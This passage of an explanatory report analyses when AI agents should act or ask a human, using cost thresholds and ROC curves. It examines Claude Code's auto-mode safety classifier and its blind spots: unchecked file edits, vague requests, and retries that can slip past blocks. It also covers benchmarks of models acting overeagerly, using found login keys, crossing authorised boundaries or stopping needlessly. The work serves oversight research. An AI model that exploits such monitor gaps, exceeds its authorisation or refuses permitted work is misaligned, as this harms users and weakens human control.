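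Elkan also notes that some simple classifiers give probabilities that are far too close to 0 or 1 but still rank cases in roughly the right order. He recommends ignoring these classifiers' stated probabilities and finding the best cut-off by experiment. That could work for the office agent's 900 minor cases, but its five severe cases are too few to find a cut-off near one in 100,000.

A developer can often avoid estimating such a small probability by showing that an action cannot cause a severe loss. The office agent's expected loss from acting averages $11.13 per action, over five times the cost of a question. If it couldn't tell its actions apart, it would do best to ask every time, assuming a perfect reviewer. It therefore needs evidence to justify *not* asking, which is easy to find for many actions. Moving a meeting, for example, cannot empty a bank account. For transfers, the developer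 can create this evidence by limiting how much the agent can send without approval. If the limit is $1,000 and a wrong transfer can cost no more than that, the threshold rises to 0.2%. About 1,500 transfers without a loss would then be enough to rule out a higher risk with the same 95% confidence.

### Deciding partway through a task

An agent can also ask for help partway through a task, when it has some evidence about how the work is going. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small language model that can hand over to a larger one while still writing an answer. The comparison of costs is similar when an agent escalates to a person.

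At each step, the small model has an estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be right. It should hand over if this estimate is below

*q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*.

The terms are as follows:

- *q* is the probability that the stronger model gets the answer right. The less reliable the stronger model, the lower the threshold.
- *γ* is the one-off cost of handing over, and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. Expensive handovers lower the threshold.
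- *κ* is the cost of each step by the small model, *T* is the total number of steps, and *t* is the current step. The last term is the cost of the steps still to come, which handing over would save. It raises the threshold early on and shrinks to zero by the end.

The formula comes from comparing the cost of handing over now, *γ* + (1 − *q*)*L*, with the expected cost of finishing alone. If the stronger model is always right and the remaining steps have zero cost, the formula reduces to 1 − *γ*/*L*, as in Theorem 1.

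Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time, a wrong answer costs 1, a handover costs 0.15, and each of 40 steps costs 0.002. The threshold is then 82.8% at the first step (0.90 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002) and 75% at the last (0.90 − 0.15).

A stronger model's errors affect the threshold differently from a reviewer's. The stronger model writes a new answer, which may be wrong even when the small model would have been right, while a reviewer only approves or blocks. If the stronger model is wrong 0.1% of the time, handing it a task that the small model has a 0.01% chance of getting wrong increases the risk of error, even if the handover is free. A reviewer could still usefully check a $200,000 transfer with the same 0.01% risk.

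The formula also leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding again. Waiting can help because the next step may show whether the small model is heading towards a correct answer. Shaikh finds the optimal policy by working backwards from the last step, and compares it with the formula in a simulation that uses the costs above and a small model that is right 60% of the time.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Correct answers | Computing cost per task |
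|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the formula | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Optimal policy | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The formula's first threshold, 82.8%, is well above the small model's average chance of success, so the model hands over 62% of tasks after a single step. The optimal threshold stays between 2% and 8% until the last step, when no more evidence can arrive and the threshold jumps to 75%. This pattern depends on a low cost per step. When Shaikh raised that cost tenfold, the optimal threshold started near 100%, fell to about 20% near step 37 and then rose again. The optimal policy scores higher than the stronger model alone, which gets 90.1% right in the simulation, but Shaikh gives this no weight because the simulation assumes that the stronger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

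Shaikh also proves that, at the formula's threshold, misjudged probabilities add an average cost of at most *L* times the average size of the misjudgement. The office agent's $10,000 figure follows the same pattern, since it is five percentage points of $200,000. In another simulation, Shaikh made some failing answers look like successful ones. When 30% of the failures looked successful, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%. The small model handed over fewer tasks when it should have handed over more, because it rated its wrong answers as likely to be right.

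The paper includes one test on real models, in which a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion on 257 short programming tasks. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. The small model's chance of success was estimated from how uncertain it was about each word or symbol as it wrote, and it handed over as soon as the estimate dropped below 50%. This happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly less text than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned failing answers early. Shaikh measures cost by the amount of text and counts the large model's output the same as the small one's, which understates the pair's true cost.

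A fairer comparison is with letting the small model finish every answer and then handing over those with the lowest confidence. To solve 75% of the tasks, that approach used 21,273 tokens (the short pieces of text that models generate), while handing over midway used 14,841. But the test used one fixed threshold, so it doesn't show how well the optimal policy works with real models. It also covered only one set of tasks and one pair of models.

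A model writing an answer can safely wait for more evidence because it can throw away a bad draft, but an agent with tools can safely wait only until its first irreversible action. In the "clean up old branches" example, listing the remote branches and building the pattern change nothing, and they show the agent exactly what it would delete. If those steps are quick, the agent should usually take them first and ask just before the deletion, when its estimate of the risk is best and its question can be specific. If they would take hours, it may be better to ask at the start.

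### Options other than acting and asking

An agent can often reduce its uncertainty without involving the user. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, an online statistics lesson, describes a decision-maker who can accept one of two hypotheses or first make another observation at a fixed cost. Each kind of wrong choice has its own loss. For an agent, another observation is a check, such as comparing the account number on an invoice with the one on the supplier's previous invoices.

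Suppose a payment has a 0.5% chance of going to the wrong account, with a loss of $1,000. Paying without asking costs $5 on average, and asking costs $2. Suppose also that a check costs 5 cents, catches 90% of wrong accounts, and flags 5% of correct ones. If the check doesn't flag the account, the risk drops to about 0.05% and the agent should pay, with an expected loss of 53 cents. If the check flags the account, the risk rises to about 8% and the agent should ask. Checking first and asking only when the check flags the account costs about 66 cents on average, a third of the cost of always asking.

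A check is worth its cost only if some possible result would change what the agent does. If the same payment could lose $200,000, even a clean result would leave an expected loss of about $106, and the agent should still ask. It should therefore skip the check and save the 5 cents.

The agent can also make the action easier to undo. If it mistakenly deletes the folder in which 40 people each have $500 worth of work, the loss is $20,000 without a backup and $2,300 with one. Suppose making a backup costs 50 cents and a question still costs $2. To minimise expected cost, the agent should delete the folder straight away if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.003%, make a backup first if it is between 0.003% and 0.065%, and ask if it is higher. Without the option of a backup, it would have to ask whenever the risk was above 0.01%, so the backup avoids many questions about deletions that are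 very probably fine. These figures assume that someone notices the mistake while the backup still exists and that the agent cannot delete the backup as well.

The agent can also do nothing, as Horvitz's LookOut did when a user probably didn't want to schedule an appointment. Doing nothing costs the value of the action, *b*, if the user would have wanted it. The agent should then ask only when *p* is between *c*/*L* and 1 − *c*/*b*, which resembles the middle band in Chow's rule. Suppose an optional invitation is worth $5 and the possible loss from sending it is $20. The office agent should send it if the risk is below 10%, ask if the risk is between 10% and 60%, and not send it if the risk is higher. If the invitation is worth only $1, asking is never worthwhile because a question costs $2, so the agent should send the invitation only if the risk is below about 5%.

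## Trade-off curves between misses and false alarms

A developer who has only rough risk scores, not accurate probabilities, can look for the best threshold by trying many of them on labelled actions and recording the misses and false alarms at each. The results form a curve that shows how many extra false alarms the developer must accept to avoid a given number of misses.

### Two overlapping distributions

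Suppose a risk model scores each of the office agent's actions, and the agent asks first whenever the score is above a threshold *k*. Harmful actions score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless actions because some harmless actions look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. Harmless actions above *k* are false alarms, and harmful actions below it are misses.

The simplest version of signal detection theory assumes that the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. If we measure scores in standard deviations and set the average harmless score to zero, the average harmful score is the distance between the groups. The theory calls this distance discriminability, or *d*′ ("d-prime"). The false-alarm rate *F* and the recall *H* are then

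*F* = Φ(−*k*) and *H* = Φ(*d*′ − *k*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations from its average. If *z* is the inverse of Φ, we can work backwards from the two measured rates:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The criterion is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It is zero if the agent's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, positive if the agent leans toward acting without asking, and negative if it leans toward asking. The office agent's 95% recall and 5% false-alarm rate give a *d*′ of 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 and a criterion of zero.

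These formulas can help show whether an agent misses harmful actions because it is reluctant to ask or because it judges risk poorly. Suppose two agents both miss 17% of harmful actions, but one has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the other 30%. Their *d*′ values are about 3.3 and 1.5. If each lowers its threshold for asking until it misses only 5%, the first agent's false-alarm rate rises to 5%, which its user may well tolerate. The second agent's rises to 57%, so it needs a better way of recognising risk.

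### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. At a very high threshold, the agent never asks and sits in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the agent asks about everything, in the top right corner. An agent that asks at random falls on the diagonal between these corners. The better the scores separate harmful from harmless actions, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where recall is 100% and there are no false alarms.

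The table shows points along the office agent's curve, with *d*′ fixed at 3.29. The cost includes $2 for every question and an average loss of $1,113 for every miss, assuming a perfect reviewer.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | False alarms | Misses | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57.9% | 99 | 421 | $470,000 |
| 1% | 83.2% | 990 | 168 | $190,000 |
| 5% | 95.0% | 4,950 | 50 | $67,000 |
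| 13.1% | 98.5% | 12,990 | 15 | $45,000 |
| 20% | 99.3% | 19,800 | 7 | $50,000 |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds 3,960 false alarms and prevents 118 misses. Raising it from 13.1% to 20% adds another 6,810 false alarms and prevents only eight misses, which is no longer worth it.

### Equal-cost lines

The best point on the curve can also be found with a straight line. If π is the base rate, the average cost per action is

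*c*[π*H* + (1 − π)*F*] + *L*π(1 − *H*).

A small increase in the false-alarm rate, Δ*F*, adds (1 − π)*c*Δ*F* to this cost. A small increase in recall, Δ*H*, saves π(*L* − *c*)Δ*H*, because each miss avoided saves the loss but costs a question. The cost stays the same when these amounts are equal, so all the points with a given cost lie on a line with the slope

Δ*H*/Δ*F* = (1 − π)*c* / [π(*L* − *c*)].

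The slope is (1 − base rate) × false-alarm cost, divided by (base rate × miss cost), where miss cost is the full cost of a miss minus the cost of a question.

Lines closer to the top left corner have lower costs, so we find the best threshold by sliding a line of this slope towards that corner until it just touches the curve. For the office agent, the slope is 99 × 2/1,111, or about 0.18, and the line touches the curve at a false-alarm rate of 13.1%. If the base rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the slope would be 1.8, and the best point would have a false-alarm rate of 3.4% and a recall of 92.9%. Rarer harm makes the line steeper, so the agent should ask less often, while costlier misses make it flatter, so the agent should ask more often.

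This is the rule *p* > *c*/*L* in another form. The slope of the ROC curve at a given threshold score is how common that score is among harmful actions divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Combining this ratio with the base rate gives the probability that an action with that score is harmful, which at the best point is $2/$1,113, or about 0.18%. The calculation therefore shares the weakness of any threshold based on the average loss, so a developer who can sort actions by severity should draw a separate curve and line for each level.

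### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is also the average recall over all false-alarm rates, but most of these rates are irrelevant for an agent, such as the 99% of the range above a 1% limit if users will not tolerate more than that.

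Two hypothetical risk models each have an area under the ROC curve of 0.95. The first scores 5% of harmless actions above every harmful one but ranks everything else perfectly. The second scores 90% of harmful actions above every harmless one but can't distinguish the other 10% from harmless actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first model's recall is zero and the second's is about 90%. At 5%, the first model's recall rises to 100%, while the second's stays at about 90%. Since the area is the same for both, a developer choosing between them should compare recall at false-alarm rates that users would accept, or measure the area under only that part of the curve.

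An ROC curve also doesn't show what share of an agent's questions are warranted, because neither of its axes depends on the base rate. A precision-recall curve plots that share as precision. When the office agent's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, its recall drops from 95% to 83%, but its precision rises from 16% to 46%. If the base rate were 0.1%, the ROC curve would be the same, but precision at the 1% false-alarm rate would be below 8%.

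A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage. Coverage is the share of actions that the agent takes without asking, and risk is the share of those actions that are harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the office agent handles 94.1% of its actions alone, and about one in 1,900 of these is harmful. At 1%, it handles 98.2% alone, and about one in 590 is harmful, which is roughly three times the risk. This is probably the most useful of the three curves for deciding how much work to delegate, but measuring the risk requires labels for actions that nobody reviewed at the time.

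### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published the miss and false-alarm rates for the safety classifier that replaces the user's approvals in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a research preview on 24 March. It became generally available in July and has been the default on several paid plans since August. A later release made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

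Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check, as do edits inside the project folder. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which has two stages:

- The first stage answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
- The second stage runs only if the first flags the action. It receives the same material but reasons step by step before deciding, and can clear the action.

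This saves computing because most actions never reach the slower stage. Both stages run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and leaves out tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. Including both worsened performance on Anthropic's test of overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate, but Anthropic didn't choose it because it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

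Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, the 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data outside the organisation. It used the ordinary tool calls to measure the false-alarm rate.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
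| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first stage flagged, so it lowers the false-alarm rate at the risk of more misses. Here it clears about 95% of the harmless flagged actions and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

### Better separation or only a higher threshold?

A developer could also reduce false alarms by making the first stage less cautious instead of adding a second. To test whether the second stage does more than that, we can compare *d*′ with and without it, measuring recall on the real overeager actions.

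| | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 1.51 | −1.37 | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | −2.65 | 3.6 | 0.85 |

The criterion rises, so the full pipeline blocks less readily. But *d*′ rises too, so adding the second stage also improves the separation of dangerous from harmless actions. The first stage's *d*′ of 2.9 implies that, if tuned alone to the same 0.4% false-alarm rate, it would have missed about 41% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full pipeline. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be much higher, but it is unlikely to be as high as 41%.

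The result assumes that the scores of dangerous and harmless actions have the same spread. If the scores of dangerous actions were about 2.3 times as spread out, both rows could lie on a single ROC curve, and moving the first stage's threshold would have had the same effect. Two points are not enough to rule this out. But reasoning about an action probably helps the classifier recognise a harmless one, so some real improvement is the more plausible explanation.

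More seriously, the two error rates come from different datasets. Most of the 10,000 ordinary calls were presumably routine, and a classifier can easily tell a routine test run from a mass deletion. If Anthropic had measured false alarms on harmless actions that closely resembled the overeager ones, such as deletions the user wanted, the false-alarm rate would probably have been higher and *d*′ lower. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include actions that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among the actions the classifier examines is higher than 0.4%.

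The choice of harmful cases also has a large effect on *d*′. When the synthetic data leaks replace the overeager actions, *d*′ is about 3.5 for the first stage and 4.2 for the full pipeline. A classifier's *d*′ on one pair of datasets therefore cannot be carried over to another workload.

### When the first stage alone would be better

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and both error rates hold. In a million actions, the first stage alone would let 66 dangerous actions through and block about 84,900 harmless ones. The full pipeline would let 170 through and block about 4,000. Dropping the second stage would prevent 104 misses but add about 80,900 false alarms, or about 780 for each miss prevented. The first stage alone is preferable only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

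The general formula for this indifference point is

miss cost / false-alarm cost = [(1 − π)/π] × (0.085 − 0.004)/(0.17 − 0.066).

The ratio drops to about 77 at a base rate of 1% and rises to about 7,800 at a base rate of one in 10,000. A tenfold error in the estimated base rate therefore produces a roughly tenfold error in the indifference point.

The same calculation can include the options of blocking none of these actions or all of them. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the cheapest choice depends on the cost of a miss as follows:

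| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 5 | Block nothing |
| About 5 to 780 | Both stages |
| About 780 to 14,000 | First stage alone |
| Above about 14,000 | Block everything |

The full pipeline is best over a wide range, which supports Anthropic's design for everyday work. The last row supports its advice that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic says the 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action before approving it. Many users don't review that carefully. In a study Anthropic published in August, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

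### Retries make false alarms cheaper

In auto mode, a blocked action doesn't usually interrupt the user. The classifier returns its reason to the agent, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry. Anthropic says this makes false alarms tolerable, because even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false alarm ended the session.

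When false alarms cost less, the equal-cost line is flatter, so the best classifier is more cautious. Suppose a question to the user costs $2 and a retry costs 5 cents in computing and delay. At a base rate of one in 1,000, if every block leads to a question, the first stage alone becomes preferable when a miss costs more than about $1,560. If every block leads to a retry, that threshold drops to about $39.

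Some false alarms are more disruptive than that. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and turns to the user, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The first stage alone would therefore repeatedly interrupt users in long sessions, which auto mode is meant to avoid. Even a single false alarm is disruptive if the agent can't finish the task without the blocked action.

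Retries can also increase misses, because an agent pursuing a harmful result may try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts at the same goal are unlikely to be independent, and most agents will presumably accept the block, but this risk is another reason to limit an agent to three blocks in a row.

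### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently soon after its release and found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Their 128 scenarios covered four kinds of maintenance work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. In each, the user's general intention was clear, but the request left some doubt about which objects it covered, how far the action should reach or how risky it was.

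Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the number of actions with each outcome and states that Claude Opus labelled them, with human verification. The following breakdown combines these counts with the rates in the original paper.

| | Actions the classifier examined | File edits that skipped it | All actions |
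|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 91 (27 blocked) | 51 (none blocked) | 142 (27 blocked) |
| Authorised actions | 69 (22 blocked) | 42 (none blocked) | 111 (22 blocked) |
| Miss rate | 70.3% | 100% | 81.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 31.9% | 0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones, which gives a *d*′ of about zero. On this test, it did no better than blocking actions at random at the same rate. Of the 49 actions it blocked, 55% were unauthorised, compared with 56% of all actions.

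Part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% comes from coverage. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never saw, so every unauthorised edit counted as a miss. The problem was worst in the deletion of old build files, where the miss rate was 92.9%. If the classifier had examined these edits and done as well on them as on the other actions, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%, so coverage accounts for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points.

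The choice of tasks probably accounts for most of the rest. Many of the overeager actions in Anthropic's data were recognisable from the action itself, such as using a login key the agent had happened to find. In the stress test, authorised and unauthorised targets were often close neighbours, and the right answer depended on exactly what the user's vague request covered. Anthropic also found that most of the classifier's misses came from misjudging consent. Both error rates were far higher in the stress test than in Anthropic's data, so the cases themselves were harder to tell apart. Greater leniency alone would have lowered the false-alarm rate.

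*Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes the difference to the workload and doesn't treat it as a contradiction of Anthropic's figure. The confidence interval covers chance variation among actions in these scenarios, but it can't show how the result would change with four other kinds of work. The miss rate also doesn't reflect severity.

The base rate in the stress test, 56%, is far above anything likely in ordinary use. In later tests for *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji and colleagues found that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, across five combinations of agent and model. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their base rates shouldn't be used to draw an equal-cost line for everyday work. A team that often gives agents vague instructions about shared servers should take the 81% seriously. For a programmer who mostly asks for well-defined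 changes to code, Anthropic's 17% is probably closer, though that figure has its own selection problem.

The two largest changes in error rates in the stress test also suggest that wording affects the classifier's criterion. Machine Heart reports that the miss rate fell from 94.4% for requests with the narrowest reach to 77.6% for those with the widest. The false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The classifier seems more likely to block when a request sounds dangerous, whether or not the user authorised the action.

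### Giving the classifier better evidence

Anthropic has since changed auto mode, mainly by giving the classifier more context, and the miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The added context probably helped the classifier distinguish attacks from harmless actions. The lower miss rate alone can't establish this, because a classifier that blocked more of everything would also miss fewer attacks, and Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include a new false-alarm rate.

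Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *Shall We Approve?*, so they could tell the two explanations apart. They built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command. Only the command's effect differed. For example, a command to clear temporary files might delete source code in a project with different settings. An approver that reads only the request and the command cannot distinguish the twins. One existing safety model blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the safe ones, which puts it on the diagonal of the ROC plot.

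The researchers then varied what their own approver could read. When it received the full conversation instead of the command alone, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the share of safe twins it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. The extra text had mostly made it more cautious. When the researchers ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reported its effects to the approver, it blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and only 1.0% of the safe twins, a *d*′ of about 3.3. When the approver received a model's prediction of the effects instead, it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

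The safe twins make text-only approvers look worse than they would in ordinary work, where the wording of a command is usually informative. On a separate set of 682 tasks with more varied kinds of harm, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with the approver that saw observed effects, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% with the text-based systems and 19.7% with no approval step. Auto mode had the lowest rate of the text-based systems, but Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model, so the version Anthropic deploys may perform differently.

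Running a command in an isolated copy of the environment added about half a second for each allowed command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. This method works only for effects that stay inside the copy, because restoring the copy cannot undo a sent message or payment. The researchers therefore disabled network access during these trial runs, and the approver could see only that a command had tried to connect.

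## Where language models place their own escalation threshold

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is separate from the agent, so Anthropic can adjust how readily it blocks actions. When an agent decides for itself whether to ask, its threshold comes from training, and nobody has chosen it. A developer has to infer the threshold from how the agent behaves at different levels of risk.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this for eight models, two each from the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. Using four large datasets of recorded human decisions, the models had to predict:

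- whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan application
- whether crowd workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a user would rate more highly

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a "signal", a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. The signal gives every model the same estimate of the risk, so differences in how often they escalate should mostly reflect their thresholds.

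The researchers sampled 250 cases per condition and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of stated accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%. Below it the model usually asks, and above it the model usually acts, so a low threshold means acting more. (The paper's introduction has this the wrong way round, but its formal definition and results use this meaning.)

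### Thresholds from 53% to over 100%

All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. The last column below inverts the formula 1 − *c*/*L* to show how bad an error would have to be for each threshold to be optimal.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in questions, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
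| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The prompts in these runs didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a developer who uses one of these models without adjusting its threshold accepts the trade-off in the last column. For the office agent, the thresholds of GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick would be about right for minor losses, which require a threshold of 90%, but far too low for serious ones, which require 99.8%. GPT-5-mini would act too readily even when the possible loss is minor.

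A threshold over 100% means the fitted line is still above 50% at perfect accuracy. It comes from extending the line beyond any possible case, so it shows only that the model escalates often.

A model's size doesn't predict its threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one by 25 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano by 38. Part of the GPT-5 gap may come from a difference in test data, since content filters prevented the researchers from testing GPT-5-mini on the film ratings.

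The threshold also doesn't show how consistently a model applies it. Suppose a model escalates 55% of cases when the stated accuracy is 60%, and 45% when it is 90%. Its threshold is 75%, yet its choices are close to random. Several real models' escalation rates rose in places where they should have fallen, so their thresholds are only rough summaries.

### Confidence without a stated accuracy

Agents at work are seldom told how likely they are to be right. To infer what accuracy the models assumed, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed this information and compared each model's new escalation rate with its earlier rates at different stated accuracies. Suppose a model escalates 30% of loan cases without the information, and also 30% when told its accuracy is 85%. The researchers infer that the model estimates its own accuracy at 85%. If it is right 75% of the time, it is overconfident by ten percentage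 points.

By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors offset each other. It underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident in almost every condition, by as much as 41 points.

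The method assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. If a model also becomes more likely to act when the prompt doesn't warn about errors, the method would count that as overconfidence. The 66% is therefore weaker evidence than a direct comparison of stated confidence with results, though it has the advantage of measuring the models' behavior.

A model's confidence was largely unrelated to its escalation threshold. Mixtral 8x7B was very overconfident but escalated most cases anyway, while GPT-5-mini was underconfident on most conditions but usually acted. A developer can't tell from calibration alone how often a model will ask.

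### Stating the costs

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the optimal threshold. They also tested the models with longer reasoning. The table shows how often each model made the cost-minimising choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
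| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither more reasoning nor stating the costs helped much alone. With more reasoning, it made better predictions but also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. But stating the costs helped GPT-5-mini even at its lowest reasoning setting, possibly because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the last two rows are less precise than the first two.

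These scores count every wrong choice equally, although some hardly matter. Acting costs on average 1.04 times as much as asking at a stated accuracy of 74%, but twice as much at 50%. A model that chooses wrongly only near the threshold could score 80% and still lose almost nothing, so the scores don't show how much money better prompting would save.

Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of a calculation that subtracts the accuracy given in the signal from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio and compares the result with 1. The examples covered three of the datasets and six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The tuned model made the right choice in at least 98.3% of cases in every test, and in 100% on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

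Without the signal, the tuned model's rate of correct choices fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates the model's ability, because always inventing a figure of around 80% usually leads to the right choice when the cost ratio is high or low. Such a model always asks at a ratio of 8 or more, where the optimal threshold is at least 87.5%, and always acts at a ratio of 2. The true accuracy matters most at a ratio of 4, where the tuned model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

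The fine-tuning result therefore shows that a small model can learn to apply the cost formula to a number in its prompt. This is useful when a reliable tool can supply the number, such as a fraud model that scores each payment. The result doesn't show that the model can judge its own chances of being right, which is the harder part of deciding when to ask. The experiment also gives every error in a prompt the same cost, whereas an office agent would have to work out that a wrong transfer is worse than a wrong invitation. The agent's serious errors also cost 500 times as much as a question, which is ten times the highest ratio in the training examples.

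### Agents that use tools

*AgentAbstain* is closer to real work than predicting loan decisions, because the agent carries out tasks with tools. It tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop on the other, which differs by a single change that gives it a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. Running both versions measures both missed and needless stops, although the benchmark counts outright refusals as well as questions as stops.

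The study calculates *d*′ and the criterion for each model. As before, a positive criterion means that the model leans toward acting. The last two columns below show these values converted back into approximate rates.

| Model | *d*′ | Criterion | Stops when it should | Stops when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
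| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 46% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 distinguish the two kinds of task about equally well, but Opus stops much more readily. This supports the finding that models have different thresholds. Some models also differ in how well they distinguish the tasks (*d*′), so adjusting their thresholds would not make them equally good. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro stops far more often than Gemini 3 Flash when stopping is correct, but stops needlessly about as often.

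*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer models on 156 short scenarios for which three computer science students had decided whether an agent should act. The miss rate ranged from 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 58.8% for the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while false-alarm rates were all between 19.4% and 29.0%. If the models differed only in their thresholds, the one with the most misses would have the fewest false alarms, but GPT-OSS-20B had more than most. Much of the variation must therefore come from how well the models recognise when these students wanted the agent to ask. The students agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the apparent errors are probably reasonable differences of opinion.

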